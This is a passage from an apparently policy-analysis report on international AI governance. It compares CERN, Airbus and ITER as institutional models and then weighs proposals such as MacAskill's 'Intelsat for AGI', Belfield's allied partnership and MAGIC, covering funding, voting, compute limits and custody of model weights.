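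Large members put up with this partly because they can stay out of expensive projects. The Council organises CERN's work into programmes, and a member has to join only one of the basic ones. Each member pays only for the programmes it joins and generally votes only on those. A country can also leave CERN, with effect from the end of the financial year after it gives notice. Yugoslavia left in 1961 and Spain in 1969, both largely over cost, though Spain came back in 1983.

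An outvoted member also loses very little. The convention bars CERN from military work and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available. A government that lost a vote on the next accelerator could still read the same papers as the winners, and so could governments that had paid nothing. CERN even put the software for the World Wide Web, its most valuable invention, in the public domain in 1993.

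CERN employs its own staff, who may not take instructions from any government. It owns the accelerators that everybody depends on, and it designs and buys them centrally, but universities and institutes in dozens of countries contribute in kind by building much of the detectors, the instruments that record the collisions. Despite its central control of the accelerators, CERN disclosed in 2001 that the Large Hadron Collider, its biggest machine, would cost hundreds of millions of francs more than planned. It covered the gap largely by borrowing and by cutting other research.

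A country that joins CERN late pays towards what the older members have already spent, and CERN uses the money to reduce those members' contributions. An AI project would benefit from copying this rule. Without it, a cautious government would do best to wait to join until the other members had a working model.

Two other clauses would be much more awkward for an AI project to copy. The convention requires members to exchange people and technical information, but it doesn't override their immigration laws, and members can withhold information if they think sharing it would harm their security. Members have had little to withhold in particle physics, but a government could reasonably apply the security exception to most of an AI laboratory's work.

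Russia never became a member of CERN, though it had observer status and a cooperation agreement, and Russian institutes had built parts of the detectors. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, CERN's Council decided to let the agreement lapse. Cooperation ended on 30 November 2024, and several hundred scientists at Russian institutes lost access to the laboratory. CERN kept its ties with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international organisation near Moscow.

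### Airbus

Airbus began around 1970 as a French and West German attempt to compete with American airliner makers. Britain had planned to join. According to *G.I.E. Airbus Industrie*, a company history, Britain withdrew because its Labour government decided the programme had no chance of success, but the British firm Hawker-Siddeley stayed on as a subcontractor and built the wings.

That gave Britain a way back in. The Spanish company CASA took 4.2% in 1971, and British Aerospace, which had absorbed Hawker-Siddeley, bought 20% in 1979. This left France's Aérospatiale and Germany's Deutsche Airbus with 37.9% each, according to a German account on the library platform Onleihe (2021). Moxon lists the same four shares in a later report on the group's military plans.

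Airbus was a *groupement d'intérêt économique*, a French legal form that binds companies loosely without giving them a common financial structure. The partners divided the manufacturing roughly in proportion to their shares and did it in their own factories, while the joint organisation coordinated the work and sold the aircraft. Each partner was therefore both a part-owner of Airbus and one of its suppliers.

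This gave the partners an incentive to overcharge the consortium. If British Aerospace charged an extra $1 million for a set of wings, Airbus's profit would fall by $1 million. British Aerospace would bear $200,000 of that as a 20% owner, leaving it $800,000 better off. Aérospatiale would gain only $621,000 from the same overcharge because it owned more of the consortium, while CASA, which owned less, would gain $958,000. Nobody could easily check, since each partner kept its own accounts. A joint AI project whose members sold it chips, electricity or data would have the same problem, and its smallest shareholders would have the strongest incentive to overcharge.

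Airbus, however, had a good rule for staying in business. *G.I.E. Airbus Industrie* quotes an insider who recalled that the partners "all had to be unanimous to stop us". A single government could withdraw its own company but not end the programme. In most international organisations, work stops when members fail to agree, so what happens by default can matter as much as the size of the majority required.

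Governments paid much of the cost of developing new Airbus aircraft through launch loans, which the companies repaid from a levy on each aircraft sold. If an aircraft sold badly, the government lost some of its money. The United States challenged these loans at the World Trade Organization in 2004 as illegal subsidies, and the EU complained in turn about American help for Boeing. Both largely won. The WTO let the United States retaliate against $7.5 billion of European trade a year, and the EU against about $4 billion of American trade. The two sides suspended their tariffs in 2021. Allies who backed a rival to American AI companies with cheap public loans should expect a similar complaint.

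In the late 1990s the partners disagreed about how to turn Airbus into a proper company. Aérospatiale's president, Yves Michot, said they had agreed that the new Airbus would manage programmes but not own the partners' factories, design departments or research centres. British Aerospace and the German partner replied that there was no agreement, FlightGlobal reported. Owning the factories mattered because the owner could decide which ones to close.

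In 2000 the French, German and Spanish partners in Airbus merged to form EADS. According to Ripley, Philippe Camus, who was to be one of its two chief executives, announced "We shall have control" and called 20% the "natural" level for the British. One of EADS's first actions, according to FlightGlobal, was to make Airbus a single company with its own plants in four countries. EADS owned 80% of it, and BAE Systems, the successor to British Aerospace, owned 20% until it sold its stake in 2006.

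When EADS formed, the French state kept the right to veto changes to the ballistic missile business, or to buy it, if an outsider acquired more than 10% of the group. Governments that wanted an AI company to run commercially could reserve a similar right over its model weights. France and Germany also took care to keep their shareholdings equal. Some years after 2007, FlightGlobal reported that each country's bloc held 22.5%, with the French state holding 15%. More recently the French and German states have owned about 11% each and Spain about 4%.

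Airbus's history only partly supports the lesson people often draw from it, that a joint venture succeeds commercially once it has tight central management. By the end of the 1990s Airbus was winning about as many orders as Boeing while still a loose consortium, though it had centralised sales early on, with one organisation offering customers a single range of aircraft. Becoming a single company did not solve every problem of dividing work by country. In 2006 Airbus delayed its largest aircraft, the A380, by about two years, partly because German and French engineers had designed the wiring with incompatible versions of the same software.

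### ITER

The ITER reactor, at Cadarache in southern France, is meant to show that fusing hydrogen can produce energy on a useful scale. Seven parties signed the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006) in Paris: the EU (through Euratom, its nuclear energy community), China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States.

ITER's members split construction costs in elevenths. Fusion for Energy's *Final Accounts 2025* (2026), from the EU agency that supplies Europe's part of ITER, puts France's share at 9.09%, or a fifth of Europe's contribution. Europe therefore pays about 45.5%, and the other six members pay about 9.1% each. France alone pays as much as the United States or China. The shares don't depend on national income, so India pays as much as Japan.

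Each of ITER's seven members can block the main decisions, because the total budget, the choice of director-general, changes to the cost shares and the admission of new members all need unanimity. On most other matters the members try to reach consensus and, if they fail, vote with weights that reflect their contributions. Decisions on safety and licensing also need the consent of Europe, as the host. ITER must obey French law on nuclear safety, licensing and protection against malicious acts, despite its legal immunities.

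The members contribute nine tenths of this as finished components, systems or buildings rather than in cash, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Each member's domestic agency signs contracts with the member's own industry and has the parts shipped to Cadarache, where the central organisation assembles them. The vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will contain the fusion reactions, consists of nine sectors. South Korea made four and Europe made five, the last of which arrived in October 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026).

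Each part has a fixed credit value, which the member earns when the central organisation accepts the work, whatever the part cost to make. If a part with a credit of 100 costs 180, the member absorbs the other 80. This is fair in that no member pays for another's inefficiency. But it also means that no one has to add up the machine's total cost, and that the central organisation cannot move an order from a slow manufacturer to a quicker one unless the members concerned agree, even though its director-general is responsible for the quality of components that others have bought.

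Design changes therefore become negotiations over who will make what. When ITER decided to line the reactor with tungsten instead of beryllium, it needed 48 more gyrotrons, devices that heat the plasma with microwaves. According to the European Court of Auditors, the EU's spending watchdog, Fusion for Energy offered to supply up to 16 of them in return for a matching cut in its cash contribution, to strengthen European industry in a critical technology. The offer may have been a good one, but an ordinary company would have asked for bids.

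ITER's rules on sharing knowledge are generous. A member owns what it invents while doing ITER work, but it must give all the others an irrevocable, royalty-free licence for publicly funded fusion research. It must also offer them licences for commercial fusion on terms at least as good as those it gives anyone else. A country that pays 9% gets the same rights as Europe, and it keeps them if it withdraws. Companies keep ownership of know-how they had before the project. If that know-how is a trade secret, the central organisation may use it to build and repair the reactor, but the other members get only a promise of best efforts to license it to them or sell them the part that uses it.

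### ITER's delays and what caused them

When the members signed the agreement in 2006, they expected ITER to cost about €5 billion to build and to start operating in 2016, according to *ITER parties sign agreement* from CORDIS, the EU's research news service. The dates in the table come from World Nuclear News' *New schedule agreed for Iter fusion project* for the first two plans, Nuclear News' *ITER leaders propose a decade of work before D-D operations in 2035* (2024) for the third, and a presentation by Becoulet, of ITER, for the last. First plasma is the first time the machine holds hot ionised gas. Deuterium-tritium operation uses the two forms of hydrogen that should release large amounts of fusion energy. It is the better measure of delay because its meaning has not changed.

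| Plan | First plasma | Deuterium-tritium operation |
|---|---|---|
| Original schedule | 2018 | 2026 |
| July 2010 | November 2019 | March 2027 |
| 2016 | December 2025 | 2035 |
| 2024 | Replaced by a start of research operations in 2034 | 2039 |

ITER has been delayed by 13 years so far. The European Court of Auditors puts the start of research in 2035, a year later than Becoulet does, and the end of the whole project in 2059.

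The cost to Europe has also risen several times. By 2019 Fusion for Energy expected to spend €12 billion on construction (in 2008 prices), €5.4 billion more than EU governments had approved in 2010, according to Agence Europe's *ITER nuclear fusion project could suffer further delays and cost overruns*. The 2024 plan added roughly €4.2 billion, raising Europe's estimated cost of meeting all its obligations to €25.8 billion in 2024 prices. The two totals are not directly comparable because they use different price years. No equally firm figure exists for ITER as a whole, because of how the credits work.

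In his presentation, Becoulet blames ITER's delay on late deliveries (including that of the vacuum vessel), quality problems, difficulties with the regulator, Covid and unrealistic plans. In November 2022 ITER identified defects in two key components, and NucNet later reported progress on repairing the vessel sectors and their thermal shields. According to Nuclear Engineering International, starting in 2025 as planned would have meant running a machine with known faults.

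Becoulet's list does not include the division of work, which is unsurprising from an ITER official, since he works for the members who divided it. But late deliveries and poor quality are to be expected when seven agencies separately order parts that must fit together within millimetres. The unrealistic plans may have a similar cause, because it is easier to get seven governments to approve an optimistic schedule.

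Still, new kinds of machine often run late under a single owner too. The National Ignition Facility, a fusion laser that the United States built alone, was finished years late and far over its original budget. ITER has also done much better recently without changing who makes what. According to ITER (2025), the project was somewhat ahead of its 2024 schedule and under budget in November 2025. By July 2026, workers had installed the sixth of the nine sector modules almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). A newly extended schedule is easier to beat, but the improvement suggests that management caused a good part of the earlier delay. Splitting the manufacturing probably slowed ITER, but nobody can say by how many years.

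The members have been slow to commit to the new plan. In June 2024 the ITER Council took note of it and let the project work to it while leaving the overall cost undecided. ITER (2024) says the Council endorsed the "overall baseline approach" that November. By September 2025 the Council had not formally approved the plan, according to the European Court of Auditors. The project has carried on, and ITER (2026) reported in June that members were pleased with its progress under the 2024 plan. Seven governments with a veto over the total budget can apparently keep a project going for years without agreeing to pay for all of it.

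ITER's members will eventually have to amend their treaty, which requires ratification by all seven, or write a new one. The current treaty came into force in 2007 and expires in 2042. The Council can extend it by ten years at most, to 2052, which is seven years before the project is due to end. France's decree for the reactor also requires it to be in operation before April 2037 unless France grants an extension, which leaves only two or three years for delays.

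Russia's position in ITER is different from its position at CERN. It is a full member of ITER and attended the Council meeting in June 2026. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reports that the EU has sanctioned Moscow but still relies on Russian expertise and technology for the reactor. The CERN convention allows two thirds of the members to expel a country that fails to meet its obligations. The ITER agreement has no such clause, and Russia could refuse to ratify an amendment that added one. A member is also hard to remove when it makes parts the others need.

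Britain took part in ITER through Euratom, so it lost its place when it left Euratom in 2020 and ceased to be a member of Fusion for Energy. Switzerland dropped out the same year, when a cooperation agreement expired, and rejoined Fusion for Energy in January 2026. A middle power that joined an AI project through a larger bloc would need to stay in the bloc to keep its place.

### The three compared

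| | CERN | Airbus | ITER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid | Member states, by national income | Partner companies, with repayable government loans | Europe about 45%, six others about 9% each, nine tenths of it in kind |
| Who voted | One vote per state | Partner companies, which had to be unanimous to stop the programme | Unanimity on the main matters, otherwise votes weighted by contribution |
| Who did the work | Its own staff, with detectors from many institutes | The partners' factories, roughly by share; a single company since about 2001 | Each member's industry, with central assembly |
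| Who got the results | Everybody | The partners, as profits and skills | All members, through equal licences |
| What went wrong | Cost overruns, two departures, the break with Russia | Hidden costs, quarrels over factories, a 17-year trade dispute | Main operation 13 years late, rising costs, an expiring treaty |
| What was at stake | No weapon and little direct commercial value | A large market | A possible market, decades away |

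CERN is the only one of the three that makes every decision by equal votes, and the only one whose results gave no member an advantage over another. States may accept equal votes more readily when no member stands to gain such an advantage, though one case cannot prove this. Intelsat also fits the pattern, since it mostly reserved weighted votes for decisions about money. A state that pays a fifth of the cost of a frontier model would probably not accept one vote in 25 on who may use it.

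ITER has become a little more like Airbus as fusion has attracted private money. Its members now run a programme to pass expertise to fusion companies, and Fusion for Energy's offer to make gyrotrons had an industrial purpose. If members of a joint research project start to expect a product, they will want the work that teaches them how to make it.

### What carries over to training one model

Countries can build parts of a reactor or an aircraft separately, as Europe could with five ninths of ITER's vacuum vessel. They cannot divide a training run this way, because its thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly. Companies have spread single training runs over several data centres, but each run had one owner and one engineering team, and the sites had to keep pace with one another. A run that depended on seven national data centres, each under its own agency, would stop whenever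 one of them did.

Members could still contribute in kind, by providing chips, electricity, buildings, data in their own languages and staff. ITER's fixed credits would suit some of these contributions badly. A reactor vessel sector is still usable if it arrives two years late, but chips would have lost much of their value by then, so an AI project would have to reduce the credit over time or ask for cash. ITER also takes members' contributions into account when it distributes staff posts, and limits each appointment to five years. Either rule would make it harder for a laboratory to compete with Anthropic and OpenAI for a few hundred exceptional researchers.

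Running a finished model is much easier to divide than training it, because each request can go to a different machine. An ITER-style arrangement might work well for this. Each member could build a data centre at home and run the model for its own hospitals and universities, and its industry would gain experience in operating the centre. Members would also have some custody of the model. Earlier joint projects settled custody almost by accident (Intelsat's members had the earth stations, and ITER's host has the reactor). Testing is also easy to divide, since several national teams can examine the same model separately and compare results.

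CERN's central laboratory, which spends cash and answers to a council, is the closest fit for the training itself. A project on this model would be harder to fund because governments like to spend money at home, which is presumably why ITER's members chose to contribute parts rather than cash. A finance minister may ask why the country should pay for a data centre abroad when it could have its own. CERN's members accepted paying for a shared laboratory, but its budgets have always been small by the standards of frontier AI.

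The rules on knowledge are the hardest to transfer to AI. CERN's rule, that everybody gets the results, would mean an open-weight release, with all its drawbacks. ITER's rule, that every member gets an equal and irrevocable licence, suits fusion better than AI. A member with a copy of the weights needs only enough computers to use the model, while one with a fusion licence still has to spend many billions and many years building a power station. Each copy is also another place from which someone could steal the model, so giving seven members full rights would mean protecting it in seven places.

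ITER's exemption for existing know-how would also remove most of the value of an AI agreement. The project would probably start from methods that Anthropic, Google or OpenAI already had and treated as trade secrets. Under ITER's terms, the joint laboratory could use those secrets to build and maintain its systems, but the member governments could not demand to see them. The company could therefore start again without its partners, who would still need its methods to build a system themselves.

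The ITER agreement does not require any member to transfer material, equipment or technology contrary to its national export controls. This has been tolerable in fusion because the parts travel to the reactor and the members mostly want published science. If an AI treaty had the same clause, the US Commerce Department could have sent its letter of June 2026 to the joint laboratory without the United States breaking the treaty. The Intelsat agreement was stronger, because American officials in the 1960s exempted from their export restrictions whatever it obliged them to disclose. An AI treaty would need a similar obligation that specifically names the model weights and training methods.

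An AI project would also need to change Airbus's default rule, under which work continues unless every partner agrees to stop. That rule protects a commercial programme from a timid partner, but in an AI project the partner who wants to stop may have found something dangerous. ITER's rule has the opposite fault, since one government could hold up a budget for longer than a frontier model stays at the frontier. The founders could let funding continue unless most members objected, but release a new model only once most agreed.

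CERN could break with Russia fairly easily because its results were already public and it only had to stop admitting people. The break has proved much harder for ITER. If Russia withdrew, it would keep its licences, but that would do its former partners little harm. A country that left an AI project with a copy of the weights would keep a working model, and the remaining members could only respond by training a better one.

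## What would a project that includes the United States look like, and why would it join?

If the United States joined an international AI project, it would start far ahead of the other members. Since 2022, 72% of the world's new AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. By contrast, none of ITER's members had a fusion power station when they agreed to build a reactor together. The most detailed plan for an American-led AI project is modeled on Intelsat, which also began with one member far ahead of the rest.

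### The "Intelsat for AGI" plan

In January 2026, Will MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, published *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, which combines his reasoning with a draft treaty in plain English. He calls it unfinished and is sure that many of the details are wrong, but he wants a worked-out design to exist in case politicians suddenly become willing to sign a treaty. By AGI he means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise, a stricter definition than many authors use. He wants the project to have a monopoly on developing AGI, at least for a while, so that the developers can slow down when the work becomes dangerous. He also wants to prevent any single country from controlling the result.

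In MacAskill's proposal, a small group of democracies would first agree among themselves and then make a deal with the United States, much as the Europeans insisted on negotiating in common in 1964. The nine founding members would be the Five Eyes countries, which already share secret intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, whose suppliers are essential to the chip industry. Other countries, including China, and companies worth more than $1 trillion could buy a stake later, though companies would get no votes. MacAskill accepts that this is unjust to most of the world's population, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to get any real international control.

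MacAskill's plan would include Germany and the Netherlands among the founders and invite the EU to join later. Countries that break the plan's rules would lose all AI-related trade. But the EU makes trade policy for its members, so Germany and the Netherlands would need its consent from the start to impose such a ban.

The members would contract one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, rather than set up their own laboratory, and the project would own the resulting models. With 52% of the votes, the United States could decide most matters alone, but it would need support from other members to choose the contractor. A company that wasn't chosen would be in a difficult position, because the treaty would also stop it from training larger models without permission. Hiring all three would avoid excluding any of them, but they would then either keep racing one another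 inside the project or have to pool their trade secrets. Miles Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, sets out a similar plan and suspects that governments would have to grant special permission under antitrust law.

The project would pay for training runs perhaps 3 or 10 times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. MacAskill wants it to gain a lead big enough to leave time for caution, and he would accept AGI arriving sooner to get that lead. Governments could help by promising to buy chips years ahead, commissioning power plants and waiving environmental rules.

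The growth of AI computing capacity gives a rough estimate of that lead. Bogaart and colleagues report that the amount added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If rivals' largest runs grew at the same rate, they would match a run 3 times larger after about 14 months, and one 10 times larger after about two and a half years. MacAskill thinks even pauses of a few months could be hugely valuable, so either lead would be more than enough, provided nobody stole the model.

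That proviso is why Brundage proposes a different order. His project would first build chips and data centres secure against the most capable governments, then work out how to keep very advanced AI safe, and only then pool its members' computing power to scale up. He argues that if members combined their best methods before securing them, someone would probably steal them, perhaps someone reckless. MacAskill also wants very strong security, but he wants the larger training runs to begin fairly soon, because he expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade and doubts that politicians would pay for anything bigger. Brundage's order is safer if companies wait for the project, but they would have no obvious reason to.

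### When the treaty would expire

MacAskill's treaty would be interim, like Intelsat's. Members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years after AGI is developed or by 2045, whichever came first. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when AGI had arrived.

The committee could find it hard to decide whether AGI has arrived. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said the model probably marked the beginning of AGI, and its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. On that definition, the five years would have already started and would end in September 2031. On MacAskill's definition, which requires AI to do essentially all tasks at a lower cost than human experts, they probably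 would not have started. The draft doesn't include appointing the committee among the major decisions that need a supermajority, so the United States might be able to choose the committee's members alone.

A deadline five years after AGI is also very late. MacAskill thinks much more powerful systems could follow AGI quickly, so the members might make most of the important decisions under the interim terms, as Intelsat's members did. The draft sets no penalty for missing the deadline.

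### The training limit

Under the draft treaty, members may not train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP unless the project approves. They must also accept oversight to verify that an approved model isn't becoming able to meaningfully automate AI research. This is less strict than MacAskill's own summary of the plan, in which members ban all frontier training outside the project. A company could presumably get permission to train a very large model for drug discovery, but inspectors would have to be confident that it was poor at programming neural networks.

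OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, was almost at MacAskill's limit by the autumn of 2026. It took nearly an octillion (10^27) calculations to train, according to New York Times figures that Parekh (2026) repeats in *AI*. Developers rarely publish such numbers, so any count of the models above the limit would be guesswork, but if one of the strongest models of September 2026 was just below it, there were probably few above it. The next generation will almost certainly pass it. When MacAskill proposed the limit in January, it would have left the companies about one more generation. If governments signed the treaty now, it would stop the leading developers roughly where they are.

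Members would then have to decide whether to raise or lower the limit, and there are good arguments for both. Epoch AI projected how many models would pass various thresholds and concluded that regulators would have to cope with a large number or raise the threshold over time. Raising the threshold makes sense for a rule that only triggers paperwork, such as the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A limit meant to prevent dangerous models may instead need to fall, because better methods let developers do more with the same compute, so a model trained just under 10^27 FLOP in 2029 would be more capable than GPT-6 Astra. MacAskill leaves adjustments to the project. Since changing the limit is not on his list of major decisions either, the United States could perhaps raise it alone to suit its own companies.

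### A looser design and a stricter one

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) prefers a partnership between the US government, its democratic allies and the leading Western companies. His model is the F-35 programme, in which Lockheed Martin builds fighters for a group of allied governments. Partners fall into three tiers depending on what they pay, and their tier affects how much technology they receive, which subcontracts they can bid for and when they get their aircraft. The United States makes the decisions, gets first access and benefits most.

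Belfield's partnership would begin with a pilot. Its members would commit in advance to buying the next generation of AI chips, since companies would already have ordered the current one, then build a cluster in the United States and train one frontier model on it. If that went well, they would repeat this with each new generation, every year or two. Private developers would join gradually. They could still legally train frontier models, but chipmakers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually only to the partnership, while companies would get the older chips later. This would probably be easier to enact than a training ban. It would also give the partnership considerable power over Nvidia, which would have to accept having one dominant customer.

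Belfield expects the US government to consult its allies and then decide, without giving them a vote. He thinks their influence would come from the terms they negotiated before joining and their ability to leave. That is a weaker position than any member had in Intelsat, where the Europeans could at least delay a contract for sixty days. He ranks the allied project against a private one and a purely American one on seven qualities. It comes first on legitimacy, safety and three others, second on security, and last on feasibility. These are one author's judgements, but they suggest that an allied project would be harder to achieve than the alternatives even if Washington gave up very little.

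*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) goes much further and proposes a single laboratory with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. Member governments would order cloud companies to block training runs above a set size. They would also check one another's enforcement and restrict exports of AI chips to countries that stayed out. The laboratory would be in a neutral country such as Singapore and cut off from the internet, and its scientists would sign agreements not to do similar work after leaving. It would start with models at about the level of GPT-4 and try to make them provably safe before building anything stronger. If it could not, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough.

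Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a limit of 10^24 FLOP, which they would lower as methods improved. GPT-4, which was already on sale when they wrote, had used about 20 times that by Belfield's figure, and GPT-6 Astra used nearly 1,000 times as much. *Taking control* (2023) also pairs MAGIC with a global cap on compute, so that MAGIC's researchers could work without being drawn into a race.

| | "Intelsat for AGI" | Allied partnership | MAGIC |
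|---|---|---|---|
| First members | The United States and eight allies | The United States and democratic allies, including Taiwan | A coalition that might include the United States and China |
| Who builds | One or more contracted companies | Companies in partnership with governments | Its own scientists |
| Who decides | The United States on most matters, a supermajority on major ones | The United States, after consulting | Member states, with no voting rules yet |
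| Data centres | Half in the United States | In the United States | At one neutral site |
| Other developers | Need approval above 10^27 FLOP | Get the best chips last | Banned above about 10^24 FLOP |

MAGIC would do the most to prevent a race, but it depends on an agreement much harder to reach than one to build a joint laboratory. Governments would have to stop their own leading companies from developing frontier AI before the consortium had produced anything. Hausenloy and colleagues set aside political feasibility, and suggest only that the United States and a few other countries could begin with national bans. If those countries did so, much of the danger would recede whether or not anyone built MAGIC.

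### What the United States would gain

The usual American alternative to a joint project is a national one. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) notes that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy (2025), in *A Joint International AI Lab*, weigh that idea against a joint laboratory. They model the laboratory on the highest-security biological laboratories, which suits a body that mainly has to contain something dangerous. A case for American membership has to show that partners bring something Washington could not get alone, and the reasons MacAskill and Belfield give vary a lot in strength.

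Sharing the cost was a better reason to join in 2024 than it is now. Belfield expected the largest clusters to cost hundreds of billions of dollars, which he thought would mean "betting the company" even for the richest firms. Investors have since proved willing to fund spending on that scale. Parekh mentions a compute bill of $750 billion in the draft filing for Anthropic's share sale. In MacAskill's plan, the eight allied founders would hold 15% of the equity and invest in proportion. He also reserves a tenth of the equity for countries that merely keep the rules. If the other shareholders covered that tenth in proportion to their stakes, the eight allies would pay about $167 billion of every $1 trillion raised, and the United States about $578 billion. The allied money would help, but it is less than a quarter of one American company's compute bill. Cost-sharing would matter more if investors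 became less willing to fund these companies.

Chips are a better argument for joining, though American buyers are already near the front of the queue for them. A treaty could make supplier countries' cooperation permanent. The Netherlands and Japan already restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China, largely because the United States pressed them to, but a future Dutch government could relax the rules. MacAskill imagines suppliers promising their most advanced chips only to the project and expanding their factories to meet its orders. He thinks the extra demand would leave the companies no worse off.

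Belfield adds that Britain and Canada have researchers the project would need, and that Canada, France and Scandinavia have cheap electricity. MacAskill thinks that talented foreigners might hesitate to help build AGI that the United States alone would control, and that some Americans might prefer a joint project to a purely governmental one. This is plausible for a few hundred exceptional people, which is enough to matter in this field. But the US government does not seem to value them very highly, since its June 2026 order locked out Anthropic's own foreign employees.

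The strongest argument for including partners may be that they would make an American project less frightening to adversaries. An adversary that fears a surprise attack with advanced AI could be somewhat reassured if several governments knew when each large training run began, since Washington could not easily plan such an attack without their noticing. Belfield also thinks that having to explain decisions to allies would lead to better decisions and make it harder for a government to misuse the system at home. But most of the benefit of such a check would go to people outside the negotiations, such as American voters, while the treaty would have to be signed by the president, whose use of AGI it would limit.

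### What the allies could threaten

If the benefits aren't enough to persuade the United States to join, MacAskill suggests that allies could apply pressure. They could withhold chips and chipmaking machines, or offer them to China instead. They could forbid their citizens to work on American projects, close their markets to American AI, or start a rival project. He adds that some countries could threaten cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or even war.

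The threats of force would come from China and Russia, since it is hard to imagine an American ally attacking the United States. Selling to China would mean arming the country that Japan and South Korea most want American protection against. Belfield doubts that the East Asian allies could do without that protection, or that Britain or France would extend their nuclear umbrellas to replace it. He concludes that the allies' chip leverage is real but limited, and that a project without the United States would be very much their second choice. Such a project might still slow the Americans down enough to make including the allies worthwhile.

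An embargo on chipmaking machines would also work slowly, because it would limit future chip factories but not affect the chips already in American data centres. Closing European markets looks more credible because the EU already regulates AI and controls access to many customers, but European hospitals and companies would lose the models they use. The rival project is credible only if middle powers could build it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that they could, and the next section examines that claim.

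MacAskill replies that the threats need not be very credible because the allies would be asking for so little, with the United States keeping control of the vast majority of decisions. But the allies would have no reason to risk a quarrel with their main protector for so little. If they got something valuable, such as a veto over releasing a model and the power to switch off data centres, the United States would be giving up something valuable too. MacAskill concedes that Washington might refuse the off switches.

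Whether the United States would join depends a lot on how much its leaders expect AI to matter. If they expect it to matter about as much as electricity did, MacAskill thinks cost-sharing will weigh most with them. If they expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own improvement enormously, he thinks they would accept much larger costs and other countries would make more extreme threats. He considers a joint project more likely in that case, but thinks leaders are more likely to hold the more modest belief. He may overestimate how far alarm would push them towards a joint project. A president who expected an intelligence explosion within a year would certainly see the danger of a solo project, but would also see more clearly what the winner stood to gain.

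MacAskill has become more hesitant about the plan since he first wrote it. He now thinks it more likely that any software-driven intelligence explosion would be fairly muted, and that ordinary commercial incentives would be enough to make AI systems safe.

### China's choice and Taiwan's place

MacAskill assumes that the United States would not accept China as a founder, so he proposes inviting China to buy in later. China would get a share of the profits, the right to buy frontier chips and a promise that no member would use AI to violate its sovereignty. The chips are probably the main attraction. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports research finding that China is more exposed than the United States to disruption of the semiconductor supply chain. Stewart also reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips into China through Malaysia.

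In return, China would have to stop training models above the limit without permission, let foreigners check that it had stopped, and accept that its main rival held most of the votes. It could buy equity only from the 23% that MacAskill leaves for all later members, including companies. Waiting would look better to Beijing if it expected to make its own advanced chips soon. Brundage notes that China is quickly building a self-sufficient supply chain and might compete with the West on compute within several years. The offer is therefore worth most to China now, while it still needs the chips, but most American politicians would find it easiest to make once China was no longer a threat.

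A project without China would also not cover Chinese models. GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, built working exploits for six versions of Firefox by studying security patches that had not yet reached users, at a cost of about $1,000 each, according to Bogaart and colleagues. A treaty that China did not sign would not stop its developers from training such models, and one that it did sign might not either, because they probably don't need 10^27 FLOP to do so.

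Belfield would still keep China out of the project, because including an adversary would make theft too likely. Instead, he would share information with China, such as edited versions of the risk assessments the partnership carried out before each training run, and eventually allow inspections. Brundage thinks that Chinese membership needs to be settled soon, and that a project open about everything except its weights and some of its methods might persuade both countries. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) takes the opposite view to Belfield's. It argues that racing is a mistake for both countries, even though the winner may gain a great deal, and that they should jointly back the world's best AI laboratory. Such a laboratory would directly remove the most dangerous rivalry, but each government would have to assume that the other's scientists were taking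 notes for a military project at home.

MacAskill's plan leaves Taiwan off the list of founders only to make Chinese membership more likely. Taiwan could invest later as "Chinese Taipei", the name it uses at the Olympics, and MacAskill suggests it might get shares at a discount in exchange for building chip factories. Leaving Taiwan out gives up much of the allies' bargaining power at the start, in the hope of a Chinese signature that may never come. The chipmaker TSMC plans to keep its leading production in Taiwan, so Taiwan is the ally with the best means of pressing the United States to share. Without it, the founding coalition's main source of leverage is the Dutch company ASML. Belfield, who expects no Chinese signature, includes Taiwan.

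### What governments agreed in 2026

Governments have so far taken much smaller steps. In June 2026, the month of the access order, members of the G7 group of rich democracies held talks about "trusted partners". On 29 September President Trump and leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose commitments are voluntary. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

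The United States and China moved slightly closer on AI in the same months. After a September summit, Washington announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In November, Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some joint guardrails, but gave no details.

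None of these arrangements gives a government shares, votes or custody in a frontier project owned by another country's companies. The accord is between the American government and American firms, so it gives a hospital in London no added protection against another order like June's. The talks with China resemble early arms control, in which rivals kept their own weapons and tried to agree on limits. If diplomacy continues this way, it will lead to inspections long before a joint laboratory.

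### Should inspectors come first?

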